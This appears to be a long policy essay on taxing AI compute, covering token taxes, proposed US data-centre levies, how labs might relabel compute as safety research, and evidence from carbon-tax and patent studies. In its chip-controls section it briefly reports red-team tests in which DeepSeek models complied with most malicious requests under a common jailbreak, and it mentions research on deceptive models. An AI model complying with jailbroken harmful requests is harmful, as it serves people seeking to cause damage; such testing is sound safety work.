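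Irwin and colleagues have worked out the idea in more detail. They would add a percentage to each bill, so a 10 percent tax on $1 of tokens would bring in 10 cents. The tax would cover only final consumption and exempt AI that businesses buy as an input, to avoid discouraging AI development. This design leaves research untaxed, even when AI agents do it, because a laboratory does not sell itself the tokens that its agents produce.

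In the short run, a token tax could even make research cheaper. A laboratory with 100 chips might divide them roughly as Anthropic divided its compute spending in the first half of 2026, with 27 for paying customers, 7 for free users, 62 for capability research and 4 for safety research. If the laboratory passes the full cost of a 10 percent token tax on to customers and they buy 10 percent less, that frees 2.7 chips it has already paid for. If it divides those chips between the two kinds of research in the same proportion as before, both grow by about 4 percent. A laboratory that rents its chips could also benefit, because weaker demand across the industry would lower the rent.

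None of this would happen at a company where customers are queuing, such as Anthropic, because other customers would take the 2.7 chips. Even there, the tax would make selling tokens less profitable compared with doing research. But in the longer run, lower income from customers would leave less money for new chips and reduce the reward for building a better model. Capability research would then slow, and safety research that depends on the same income would probably slow too.

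A token tax, like the carbon tax in the climate model, falls on a product. But the carbon tax exempts clean energy, while a token tax at a single rate applies equally to safe and dangerous models. A token tax could redirect research as the carbon tax does only if models that passed a demanding safety test were taxed less and customers were willing to switch to them. Irwin and colleagues propose separate rates for different families of models, but only because the number of tokens in the same text varies by model and language.

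Some customers would avoid the tax by running models themselves. Faivre and Cen point out that taxing only the use of outside models encourages companies to develop AI internally. They think the risk is small at a low tax rate, because building AI from scratch is expensive. But a company can instead run an openly available model on its own hardware, which Irwin and colleagues treat as an unsolved enforcement problem.

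### What legislators have proposed

The American proposals aim to raise revenue, help workers and offset household bills. Warren wants to offset rising power costs and pay for health care, education and jobs, and Casar wants a public jobs programme. In a white paper published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026) in August, Senator Ron Wyden promises help for the workers and communities most affected by data-centre construction. Bramwell (2026) reports in *Sen. Ron Wyden Pushes Bills to Tax Data Centers, Aid Displaced Workers* that a draft bill followed in October.

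Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona announced a federal trust fund for workers in *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026). Taxes on AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies would pay for it, according to *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly’s Labor-Focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (Bramwell, 2026). The tax columnist Andrew Leahey (2026) noticed that the bill taxes "computational processing" but oddly defines a unit of it as 10 kilobytes of binary data. Kilobytes measure the amount of data, not how much computation a chip does on it. A chip might perform a few calculations on 10 kilobytes or many billions.

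Two law firms reviewed the newest federal proposals in late November: Mayer Brown in *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) and Akin in *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026).

| Sponsor | Tax base | Stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warren | Energy used by data centres | Op-ed, May 2026 | Jacobs |
| Casar | Tokens | Op-ed, May 2026 | Common Dreams |
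| Kelly | AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies | Bill, September 2026 | Bramwell |
| Wyden | Receipts from data-centre services, rate undecided | Discussion draft, October 2026 | Akin |
| Gallego | 10 percent of data centres' gross revenue | White paper | Mayer Brown |
| Moreno | State and local incentives for large AI data centres, at 100 percent | Bill | Akin |
| Virginia legislature | Data centres' electricity use | Approved | Faivre and Cen |

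The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress, and Wyden is due to chair the Senate committee that writes tax law. Mayer Brown still thinks any of these taxes is unlikely to pass on its own, but that Congress might add one to a larger bill. Akin thinks Congress will find it easier to remove data centres' existing tax breaks than to create a new tax. The Senate has voted 62 to 33 to make data centres above 20 megawatts pay more of the cost of expanding the grid, according to TechRadar's *US AI data centers over 20MW could now cover more grid costs*. The bill, which now goes to the House, would raise the cost of compute as a tax would.

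One clause of Wyden's draft is closer to a tax on research than the main tax is. It would deny data-centre investments the research credit, which lowers the tax bill of companies that fund experiments. Losing the credit would make research compute more expensive without changing the cost of serving customers, but it would affect safety and capability research equally. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would be little affected at first because, according to Ramzanali, they make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax.

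Ramzanali's survey lists several purposes for taxing AI besides revenue, including discouraging layoffs and checking the power of large companies, but steering research is not among them. Faivre and Cen come closer, listing catastrophic risk among the harms a tax might price, but they say its probability and size are too speculative to measure. Brookings' *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026), by Elena Patel and Aparna Mathur, is a third survey of the proposals.

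### Whether compute is too blunt a base

The usual economic objection to taxing compute is that it discourages useful investment. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood favour taxing final consumption, including tokens, while people still do most of the consuming, because this preserves the incentive to invest in AI. Irwin and colleagues build on their work and rate a tax on calculations as a high risk to innovation and a token tax as a low one.

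Taxes on receipts are also flawed because they ignore costs. An operator with $100 million in revenue and $10 million in profit would owe its entire profit under a 10 percent tax unless it raised its prices. The Cato Institute's *Senator Wyden’s Data Center Tax Bill Mistakes REITs for an AI Subsidy* argues that even Wyden's low single-digit rate could push total taxes above 100 percent of profits in some parts of the country. A common theme among the experts in Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* is neutrality, the principle that the tax code should not favour one kind of business over another.

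Defenders of taxing AI reply that the present system is not neutral either. Ramzanali argues that tax breaks helped pay for the AI boom. Faivre and Cen concede that taxation is imprecise, but value tax offices' existing ability to collect, audit and enforce. They accept a single rate on a rough measure as second best when the exact harm varies from place to place. They also cite a model by Falk and Tsoukalas in which companies that replace workers with AI ignore the spending those workers can no longer afford. That failure would justify a corrective tax on automation.

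This dispute is mostly about investment and jobs. Neutrality isn't an advantage in a tax meant to redirect research, because such a tax has to favor some kinds of research over others. The problem with a tax on all compute is that it targets the whole AI industry rather than just the harmful part.

### A training run with two purposes

Taxing only the harmful part of AI research means deciding which compute belongs to it, and a single training run can serve both that part and safety. Suppose a laboratory spends $100 million on compute for a new model. Initial training takes $70 million, and interpretability work and tests for dangerous behaviour take $10 million. The remaining $20 million pays for a single training stage that teaches the model to follow instructions, write working code and refuse dangerous requests. About 30 percent of the examples in this stage concern safety, and without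 them the stage would have cost $17 million.

The table applies a targeted levy of 50 percent under four rules for the mixed stage. All the figures are invented.

| Rule for the mixed stage | Compute counted as safety | Safety share of the run | Levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All capability, as its main purpose | $10 million | 10% | $45 million |
| Only the extra cost of the safety examples is safety | $13 million | 13% | $43.5 million |
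| Divided in proportion to the examples | $16 million | 16% | $42 million |
| All safety, because it prevents dangerous answers | $30 million | 30% | $35 million |

A laboratory could honestly defend any of these rules. Anthropic's count in July came close to the strictest, since it counted work that advanced safety and capability equally as capability work. That is a sensible default for a regulator, but it taxes safety examples in a mixed stage and exempts the same examples in a separate one. A laboratory would therefore have a reason to separate them even if mixing them made the model safer. The second and third rules avoid this, but an auditor would need to know how much compute the stage would have used without the safety examples, or to classify millions of examples.

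Initial training can also be hard to classify. Researchers cannot study how a very capable model deceives people until somebody has trained one, so a laboratory could argue that it trained the model partly to study deception. If the law exempted training on these grounds, little would remain to tax.

### When a label is worth money

Anthropic's staff produced their best-effort labels in July, when no tax depended on them. The company spent about $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If 94 percent of that was for capability, a 50 percent levy would have cost about $2.8 billion at that level of spending. Relabeling one twentieth of the capability compute as safety would have saved about $140 million. Reported safety compute would have risen by 78 percent, from 6 to almost 11 percent of the total, with no new safety work.

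The American research credit suggests how companies behave when a label is worth billions. Meta told the tax authorities that its AI data centres were "pilot models", an experiment that might fail, according to a New York Times investigation. Yeni Şafak's *Meta claims billions in tax credits via AI 'experiment' classification* reports that the company classed commercially proven Nvidia chips as experimental supplies when it installed them in AI data centres. TechRadar's *Meta shaved $6 billion off its tax bill with 'experimental' data centers* adds that it labelled the chips for its ordinary data centres differently.

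Democratic senators say Meta saved $6.6 billion through the research tax credit between 2023 and 2025, according to Common Dreams' *Meta Under Fire for Exploiting Tax Credit to Save Billions*. By one measure, that could be more than a tenth of all research credits companies claimed. Meta says it uses the incentives as Congress intended, and its claims for the credit may be lawful. But an arguable classification can defeat the purpose of a tax rule even if it isn't fraudulent, and "safety research" is a vaguer term than "research".

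The case also suggests that ordinary financial audits would not solve the problem. TechRadar reports that Meta's auditor, EY, approved the approach and suggested that other companies adopt it. Challenges are also slow. *Sens. Probe Meta For Claiming Tax Credits On AI Data Centers* (Kim, 2026) reports that the senators asked Meta to explain itself in October 2026, nearly three years after the end of the first year they questioned, and a laboratory can release several generations of models in that time.

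The research credit rewards a company for describing ordinary business as research, and a levy on capability research would reverse that incentive by rewarding it for describing research as customer service. A tax office could require the same label on both returns, so that a company claiming the credit for a chip could not also claim that the chip only served customers. This would help to distinguish research from other uses, but not safety research from capability research, because the credit covers both. The check would disappear if Wyden's draft removed the credit from data centres.

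### What auditors and cloud providers can observe

Cloud providers already collect data on how much compute each customer uses and whether the customer is training a model or running a finished one, according to earlier work that Irwin and colleagues cite. A government could use these records to check compliance with a levy on large training runs fairly well, but not to tell safety research from capability research. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, agents trying to make a model less deceptive ran a finished model and a long series of short training jobs. Agents trying to make a model better at mathematics would produce similar records.

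Irwin and colleagues propose auditing a token tax in three stages. First, the cloud provider compares the developer's reported tokens with its own logs. If that fails, it charges a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. As a last resort, the developer has to open its internal processes to outside auditors. Nobody has yet made the first two stages work reliably, so for now only the third and most intrusive is available, and companies resist it to protect their trade secrets. A developer that owns its data centres would also keep the logs used to check its own reports.

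The second stage could be adapted to research compute. A tax office could presume that every laboratory devotes a standard share of its research to safety, and let each one prove a higher share. But if the standard were 6 percent, a laboratory whose true share was 2 percent would receive an exemption for work it never did, and would have a reason to keep its records closed. A standard of zero would avoid this. Each laboratory would pay tax on all its research compute until it proved which part was for safety, so those that did the most safety research would gain the most from opening their records. The drawback is extra paperwork for safety teams, which would burden small laboratories more than large ones.

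It would be easier to prove that compute was used for safety research if safety teams had their own chips. A laboratory could register a separate cluster, the provider could count its hours, and outside evaluators could examine what ran on it. These evaluators could build on Anthropic's plan to let outsiders monitor its measurements. They would still have to judge mixed projects, but they would no longer have to search the whole company for them. The laboratory would lose some flexibility, because it could not switch the cluster's chips to other work whenever the safety team didn't need them.

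### Compute that moves abroad

A levy on research compute is easier to escape than a tax on sales. A token tax depends on where the customer is, so it still applies if the laboratory moves its data centres. Irwin and colleagues count this as one of its main advantages. A laboratory can, however, train a model in any country with enough chips and power, then copy the finished file home. A tariff on imported chips has the same weakness, since a laboratory can install its chips abroad.

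Owners cannot move existing data centres, but they can build the next one elsewhere. Wyden's white paper favours a tax borne mainly by new data centres, whose location is still open. Faivre and Cen expect some companies to look for the lowest taxes, including by moving computation overseas. Representative Ted Lieu, who may lead a new House committee on AI, has warned that blocking construction locally would push data centres abroad, according to Mayer Brown. It is unknown how much compute a levy would move. Irwin and colleagues cite evidence that innovative firms tend to move to countries with lower tax rates, but a data centre also needs land, permits and a lot of power.

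Suppose one country does 75 of the world's 100 units of capability research and 8 of its 10 units of safety research. A uniform levy there reduces both by 20 percent, or 15 units and 1.6. The laboratories then move their largest training runs abroad, because moving those saves the most tax, and recover 5 of the 15 lost units of capability research. They leave their safety research at home. Worldwide, capability research falls by 10 percent and safety research by 16 percent. In this invented case, a levy that is neutral at home shifts the world's research away from safety.

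A government can try to tax foreign compute as well. Wyden's plan covers data centres in space, and it would apply a withholding tax to American taxpayers' payments for using any that the owner labelled as foreign, according to Nextgov's *Senate Finance panel’s top Dem proposes excise tax on new data centers* (2026). The same rule could apply to foreign data centres on the ground. It would affect a laboratory that rents compute abroad, but perhaps not one whose foreign subsidiary trains the model and owns the result. Irwin and colleagues note that multinational companies already save tax this way, by moving ownership of digital assets to affiliates.

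Charging every developer for its worldwide compute, as a condition of selling in the country, would close more of these gaps. Such a condition would be enforceable only in a large market, and imposing it might provoke retaliation. When European countries taxed digital services, which American companies dominate, the United States threatened them with tariffs. Irwin and colleagues therefore recommend that countries act as a group.

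Without such a group, a tax in one country makes compute relatively cheaper for developers elsewhere. In Jensen and colleagues' race model, this can raise or lower the risk of disaster.

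## Estimating how firms and researchers respond

A compute tax's effect on research depends on how far laboratories shift their work when one kind becomes more expensive. Nobody has measured this response in AI, so the earlier cost calculations assumed that a 1 percent change in relative cost changes the ratio of safety to capability research by 0.5 to 3 percent. The nearest measurements come from car makers, inventors in the electricity sector and medical researchers. American limits on chip sales to China are closer to the subject, but they ration compute rather than tax it, and nobody designed them as an experiment.

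### Fuel prices and car patents

In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) used patents to study whether car makers turn to cleaner engines when fuel becomes expensive. They counted only inventions patented in all three of Europe, Japan and the United States, which removes most of the low-value ones. They classed electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean, and internal combustion engines as dirty. The data cover 3,412 firms and individual inventors from 1986 to 2005.

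Oil has roughly the same price everywhere, so a simple comparison over time could mix the effect of fuel prices with the effects of anything else that changed in the same years. Aghion and colleagues therefore calculated a separate fuel price for each firm. If a firm filed two thirds of its early patents in the United States and one third in Germany, American prices counted for two thirds of its fuel price and German prices for one third, before an adjustment for the size of each economy. The weights came from patents filed before 1986, so later inventions could not affect them. Most of the remaining variation came from national fuel taxes, which makes the fuel price a reasonable stand-in for a carbon tax.

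A 10 percent higher fuel price was associated with about 10 percent more clean patents and 6 percent fewer dirty ones a year later. The elasticities are 0.97 and −0.565, so a 1 percent higher fuel price corresponds to a ratio of clean to dirty patents about 1.5 percent higher. In the earlier calculations, a targeted levy increased safety research if the corresponding response was above 1 percent, and a uniform levy did so only if it was above about 2.5 percent. The comparison is loose because a fuel price changes what customers buy, while a levy on research compute changes what research costs.

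The number of clean patents rose, not just their share, so this counts as redirection. But the average firm filed only 0.08 clean patents a year, compared with 0.23 dirty ones. At those averages, a 10 percent price rise adds about 0.008 clean patents and removes about 0.012 dirty ones, so the total falls slightly.

The study also found strong path dependence. A firm with 10 percent more past clean patents filed about 3 percent more new clean ones. A firm with 10 percent more past dirty patents filed nearly 6 percent more new dirty ones but only 1.4 percent more clean ones. Firms also followed their neighbours. A firm filed 2.7 percent more clean patents when its neighbours had built up 10 percent more clean knowledge, and 1.7 percent fewer when they had built up 10 percent more dirty knowledge.

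That last figure is hard to reconcile with Donald's finding that clean researchers learn a lot from dirty ones. The two studies measure different things, since Aghion and colleagues use inventors' locations and Donald uses citations. Citations also miss a lot. *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly-Funded R&D* (Myers and Lanahan, 2022) studied US Department of Energy grants to small firms and found that citations alone would have missed about half of the spillovers.

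Aghion and colleagues then projected when the stock of clean knowledge would overtake the dirty stock at different fuel prices. At the 2005 price, this would happen only well after 2030. A permanent 40 percent increase would bring the date forward to 2020, 15 years after the increase, but with a 10 percent increase, clean knowledge would still be behind in 2030. When they removed the influence of past patents from the simulation, the 40 percent increase had much less effect, because a new clean patent no longer made further ones more likely.

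The results vary with the statistical method. Two methods put the elasticity of clean patents at 0.97 and 0.67, but a third gives 0.19, with a margin of error that includes zero. When the period starts in 1991, the second method shows no effect on clean patents. Aghion and colleagues reasonably prefer the first method, which reproduces the actual patent totals best. All three methods show a fall in dirty patents, but its size varies widely.

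### Why efficient engines may be the better comparison

The dirty category includes patents that make petrol engines burn less fuel, which Aghion and colleagues call grey. When they separated grey patents from the other dirty ones, a 10 percent rise in the fuel price was associated with 8 percent more clean patents, 8 percent fewer purely dirty ones and 3 percent more grey ones. The grey estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero or negative. Higher fuel prices make efficient engines more valuable, but they also shrink the market for petrol cars.

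Most safety research improves a capable model rather than replacing it, so it is more like grey research than like research on electric cars. But grey research had an advantage because an efficient engine saves expensive fuel, whereas a test for deceptive behaviour saves no compute. A compute levy would therefore shrink the market for capable models without making safety research more useful. On this reasoning, safety research would respond less than grey research did, and might well decline.

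If a compute levy has an equivalent of the electric car, it is a method of building capable models with very little compute, which would come from capability research.

Government research subsidies had a clearer effect on grey research than fuel prices did. A 10 percent increase in subsidies was associated with about 0.8 percent more grey patents and no measurable change in clean ones. Most of the subsidies were for energy efficiency, so researchers seem to have worked on what the money was for.

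### Emissions trading

The European Union's emissions trading system requires power stations and factories to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. It covers only installations above certain sizes, so researchers can compare the firms that own them with similar firms outside the system. Calel and Dechezlepretre (2016), in *Environmental policy and directed technological change*, used this comparison to separate the system's effect from other changes in European energy. They found that it raised low-carbon patenting among regulated firms by as much as 10 percent without reducing their patenting in other fields.

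In the invented laboratory, a result of this kind would leave capability research at 90 units a month and raise safety research from 10 to 11. Many people in the industry would welcome more safety research without a slowdown in capability research. But "as much as" marks the top of the range, and the figure describes the effect of the whole scheme, not of a given carbon price, so we can't use it to predict what a 20 percent levy would do.

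Calel and Dechezlepretre found no sign that companies outside the EU's carbon trading scheme changed their patenting. The scheme is the closest precedent for a levy on training runs above a threshold, since both cover only the largest sources. If the same held for AI, the universities, non-profit groups and small firms below the threshold would carry on as before. This matters more for safety than for electricity, because people outside the large laboratories do part of the safety research.

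### Whether inventors change fields

Patent totals do not show who does the extra clean research. In the 2012 climate model, scientists who leave dirty research do it. Dugoua and Gerarden (2023), in *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*, checked this by following individual inventors in electricity generation. They used natural gas prices as the incentive, because solar, wind and nuclear power become more competitive when gas is expensive.

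Inventors were highly specialised. In an average year, 30 percent of active energy inventors had recently patented only in clean technologies, 60 percent only in dirty or grey ones, and 10 percent in both. A 10 percent rise in the gas price led inventors already in the clean field to produce about 5 percent more patents. To check that gas prices were the cause, Dugoua and Gerarden repeated the analysis using only the price changes due to the shale boom, which made gas cheap in North America from 2009 but not elsewhere. The results were similar on average, though they varied more with how patents were counted.

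They then estimated the effect of a carbon price of $51 a tonne, which would raise the price of gas by 54 percent. Over ten years, clean patenting would be 26 percent higher.

| Source of clean patents | Share of all clean patents, 1990–2019 | Share of the extra patents from a carbon price |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors already in clean energy | 46% | 71% |
| People new to patenting | 32% | 23% |
| Inventors from dirty or grey energy | 4% | 6.5% |
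| Inventors from outside energy | 19% | about −1% |

Hardly any of the increase comes from people who switch fields. A higher price mostly leads a field's existing specialists to do more work, and newcomers take longer to respond. A 10 percent rise in the gas price increased the number of first-time patenters by 2.6 percent over one year and by 6 percent over three years. Dugoua and Gerarden again conclude in the version published in 2025 that the response comes mainly from existing clean inventors.

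Applied to AI, these results suggest that a levy would turn few capability researchers into safety researchers within a few years. Safety research could still grow if current safety researchers had more chips and AI agents, but their number would limit that growth because someone has to judge whether the results are sound. The study may understate movement between fields, however, because it counts people as switchers only once they obtain a patent in their new field.

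### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much money it takes to get scientists to change what they study. It uses data from the US National Institutes of Health, the largest funder of medical research in the world. Most of the agency's grants go to projects that scientists propose themselves, but it also sets aside $2 million to $3 million at a time for narrow topics it has chosen, such as brain tumours in children, and offers the money to anyone willing to work on them.

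Software measured how far each call was from each scientist's earlier research by comparing the wording of the call with that of the scientist's papers, giving more weight to rare topics. Myers then looked at who applied. If scientists are less likely to apply to distant calls and more likely to apply to generous ones, the two effects together show how much money makes up for a given distance.

Scientists need a fourfold increase in expected funding to move one standard deviation further from their past work. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an early version of the study that put the amount at an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a small move. In one of Myers's examples, a researcher has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A very similar next project would be a trial of a dengue vaccine in monkeys, and a typical one would be a vaccine against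 a monkey relative of HIV. The second is about one standard deviation further from the Zika work than the first. If the same trade-off held for small sums, 20 percent more money would pay for about an eighth of that distance.

*Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019), a summary for a general audience, estimates that a 30 percent change of research subject costs about $4 million, more than the funder's ordinary grants provide. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) similarly reports that application rates depend far more on how well a call for proposals fits a scientist's past work than on how much money it offers.

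Winning such a grant changes what scientists study. Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call. Both effects faded after four or five years, which suggests that a temporary push may not redirect research for good, although the individual grants were small and were not meant to change a whole field. The published study's findings on value for money are more positive, because targeted calls seem to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the cost of moving them.

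The high price partly reflects training and taste, and partly equipment, since a single machine in a medical laboratory can cost over $100,000. Much of this should cost less in AI, because interpretability and capability researchers use the same chips, the same software and often the same models. A company can also assign staff to a new project, whereas a university scientist chooses her own. But some AI researchers hold strong views about which work is worth doing, and they can easily change employers. No study has measured the distance between the two fields with a method like Myers's.

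Prices may also matter less inside a laboratory than in a market. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, point out that scientists often get research inputs by means other than buying them. If an AI company's managers decide how many chips each team gets, the company pays the tax, and a team notices it only when the managers change its allocation. The response then depends on the judgement of a few managers, so an average over thousands of car makers and inventors is a poor guide to how the company will respond.

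### Chip controls on China

In October 2022, the United States banned the sale of the most powerful AI chips to China without a licence. The chip designer Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 for Chinese customers that calculates about as fast but exchanges data with other chips at less than half the speed. The US government restricted that chip too in October 2023, and has both tightened and loosened the rules since. In August 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain weaker chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue, which is close to an export tax on compute.

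The controls resemble a steep tax on the best chips and no tax on the rest. They made the best chips scarcer in China, but it is hard to tell by how much. Chinese companies had bought large stocks before the rules took effect, and they have since used weaker American chips, Chinese chips from Huawei, smuggled chips and data centres rented abroad. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. With a range that wide, nobody can work out what price increase the controls were equivalent to, so the controls cannot be used to estimate an elasticity.

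They do show what engineers do when compute is scarce. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips. According to its December 2024 technical report, the final training run took 2.79 million chip-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million if each chip rented for $2 an hour. The model has 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones but faster to process.

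DeepSeek's engineers also rewrote the software that moves data between chips. They arranged the work so that chips could calculate during data transfers, and they set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage those transfers. This is the clearest evidence that the export controls affected DeepSeek's engineering, because the H800's slow connections made the effort worthwhile.

The rest of the saving has other possible causes. Google researchers published large models that use only some of their parameters at a time before the controls existed. Cheaper training also helps any company undercut its rivals, as DeepSeek did in China's price war over AI services. Meta's Llama 3.1, a comparable open model from an American company with no shortage of chips, took about 31 million chip-hours to train, eleven times as many as V3. But Meta had chosen a simpler design that uses every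 parameter for every token, so we can't use that gap to measure the effect of the controls either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in January 2025 that V3's training cost was roughly in line with the long-running fall in such costs. He supports the controls, so he has an interest in denying that they backfired.

The controls seem to have pushed DeepSeek to do some efficiency work that it would not otherwise have done, in addition to a good deal that it would have done anyway. Economists call this response to expensive inputs, which Hicks described, induced innovation. It is also the main way a compute levy could redirect research without helping safety at all.

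Suppose compute is the invented laboratory's only cost, its budgets are fixed in dollars, and a levy raises the price of compute by 20 percent. At first the laboratory can do only 75 units of capability research and 8.3 of safety research a month. Its engineers then find a way to get the same results from large training runs with 17 percent less compute. Capability research returns to 90 units, but safety research stays at 8.3 unless the method also saves compute in the laboratory's smaller experiments. If the government later repeals the levy, the laboratory keeps the method and can do 108 units of capability research.

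Efficient methods also spread. DeepSeek published its techniques and let anyone download the model, so laboratories that had never faced the controls could use the same methods. A levy in one country could likewise lead to discoveries that speed up capability research in all the others.

### Safety work under the controls

Evidence about safety at Chinese companies concerns finished models rather than research. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for the American models it tested. This fits the idea that a company short of compute gives up safety first. But the center belongs to the government that imposed the controls, and the American companies differ from DeepSeek in many ways besides their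 supply of chips.

In a January 2025 test by the network company Cisco, DeepSeek's R1 model failed to block any of 50 harmful prompts. Meta's Llama 3.1 blocked only 4 percent of them, even though Meta had as many chips as it could use, which suggests that the chip shortage is not the main reason for R1's poor result. Refusing harmful requests also takes little compute compared with training the model, so a weak result probably reflects a company's priorities more than its budget.

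Safety research in China continued under the controls. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that follows the field, counted more than twice as many Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI in the year to mid-2025 as in the year before. Growing official concern and better models to study could explain the increase, and papers are a poor measure of what companies do internally. Without figures for how much compute any Chinese company used for safety before October 2022, researchers cannot tell whether scarcity moved research toward safety or away from it.

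### Replacing chips with people and algorithms

Whitfill and Wu's two estimates lead to opposite conclusions about whether a laboratory can avoid a compute tax by hiring. If the price of compute rose 20 percent relative to wages, the higher estimate implies that a laboratory would use about 38 percent less compute per employee, while the lower one implies that it would use the same amount and pay more.

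DeepSeek's experience offers some support for both. In the final training run, engineers' time did replace hardware, since better software partly made up for the slower connections. The experiments before that run may have been different. The $5.6 million excludes them, as DeepSeek acknowledges in its report, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. A company with plenty of money could have hired more researchers if they had been a good replacement for chips.

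Better algorithms are a more dependable substitute for compute. Researchers at Epoch AI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that pace, ordinary progress makes up for a 20 percent rise in the price of compute in about two months. But the laboratory would have made that progress without the levy too, so the levy would still set it back. Only extra efficiency research prompted by the levy would reduce this effect, and nobody has measured how much research it would prompt.

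The two kinds of replacement are also connected, because finding a better algorithm usually takes many experiments. If Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate is right, a tax would give a laboratory more reason to look for efficient methods but leave it less compute for the search.

### A 20 percent rise in the invented laboratory

The next table shows how the 90-and-10 laboratory would respond to a 20 percent rise in the cost of compute if it behaved like the firms in these studies. The high case treats capability research like dirty car patents and safety research like clean ones. The low case uses the separate figures for purely dirty patents (−0.83) and grey patents (0.28).

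Both cases assume that safety research does not pay the higher price. The last row assumes that it does, and uses an estimate by the economist Daniel Wilson. In 2009, he studied research tax credits in American states and found that a 1 percent rise in the cost of research in a state reduced research there by about 2.5 percent. With the invented compute shares used earlier, 0.7 for capability and 0.4 for safety, a uniform 20 percent levy raises the cost of capability research by 14 percent and the cost of safety research by 8 percent.

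| Evidence applied | Capability research | Safety research | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 90 | 10 | 10.0% |
| High: clean and dirty car patents | 81.2 | 11.9 | 12.8% |
| Low: grey and purely dirty car patents | 77.3 | 10.5 | 12.0% |
| Research tax credits, uniform levy | 65.4 | 8.3 | 11.3% |

The safety share rises in every row, but the amount of safety research rises in only two. From sampling error alone, the high estimate of that amount could be anywhere from 10.4 to 13.6 units, and the low estimate anywhere from 9.1 to 12.1.

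The high elasticity is the least likely to apply to AI research, because clean cars take customers from dirty ones and need no petrol. Safety research rarely produces a rival to the capable model, and it needs compute. Drivers also pay the whole of a 20 percent rise in the fuel price, while a 20 percent levy on compute raises the cost of research only in proportion to compute's share of that cost. If compute is a third of the cost and only capability research pays the levy, capability research becomes about 6 percent more expensive. The high elasticity then gives 10.6 units of safety research instead of 11.9.

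In the low case, the research is at least about the taxed product, as most safety research is. But part of the estimated response occurs because better engines save fuel, and safety research doesn't save compute in the same way. The 10.5 units are therefore more likely to be too high than too low. Both car estimates also count patents over two decades in an industry where a new model takes years to develop. An AI laboratory can change its plans within weeks, but compute has recently been growing so fast that a 20 percent price rise offsets only about a month and a half of that growth.

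The tax-credit case probably exaggerates the loss. Wilson found that almost all the research a state gained came from other states, so the figure of 2.5 mainly measures how easily companies move. Moving training runs to another country is harder than moving an office to another state. If a levy covered every large market, companies would have nowhere to move, and both kinds of research would fall by much less.

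Researchers could narrow this range before any tax is introduced. Laboratories already pay different prices for compute, because they rent from different cloud providers and buy different chips, and these prices change at different times. If several laboratories published every month how they split compute between safety and capabilities, as Anthropic has done for a single week, economists could test whether each laboratory's split changes with the price it pays. They could calculate that price separately for each laboratory, as Aghion and colleagues did with fuel.

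## Spending the revenue on safety research

Besides changing prices, a levy raises money that a government could spend on safety research. Laboratories do so much more capability research than safety research that even a low levy could pay for a large increase in safety work.

Suppose the invented laboratory spends its entire fixed budget of $100 million a month on compute. Compute costs $1 million a unit, and the laboratory uses 90 units for capability research and 10 for safety research. The table compares two uses of the revenue from a uniform levy. In the last column, the government buys safety research, inside the laboratory or elsewhere, and exempts that research from the levy.

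| Levy | Capability research | Safety research if the revenue goes elsewhere | Safety research if the revenue pays for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| 1% | 89.1 | 9.9 | 10.9 |
| 5% | 85.7 | 9.5 | 14.3 |
| 25% | 72 | 8 | 28 |

A 1 percent tax removes a tenth of a unit of safety research by raising the price of compute, while the revenue can fund a whole unit. The ratio is the same at every tax rate because safety research starts with a tenth of the budget. A uniform tax redirects research if more than 10 cents of each dollar raised becomes additional safety work. At a laboratory where safety gets 6 percent of research compute, as at Anthropic in July, the threshold would be 6 cents.

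### The mix of tax and subsidy in American energy

The closest test of whether the subsidy matters more than the tax comes from energy. *Transition to Clean Technology* (Acemoglu, Akcigit and colleagues, 2016) fitted a model of clean and dirty research to data on the patents, research spending, sales and employment of American energy firms between 1975 and 2004. The sample covered 1,576 firms, which produced 70 percent of energy patents, according to MIT News' *Power play*. Dirty firms had the larger stock of patents in 87 percent of the industries studied.

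The researchers then searched for the combination of research subsidy and carbon tax that gave people the highest welfare over time. They expressed the welfare loss from each alternative as a percentage cut in consumption.

| Policy | Subsidy for clean research | Carbon tax | Loss compared with the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best mix | Very high at first, then phased out | Very low at first, almost 90% after 130 years, then falling to zero | None |
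| Tax alone | None | Rises above 300% | 1.9% |
| Best constant rates | 63% | 13% | 1.0% |
| Existing American subsidy with a moderate tax | 43% | 23% | 1.2% |
| Existing American subsidy with no tax | 43% | None | Close to 100% |

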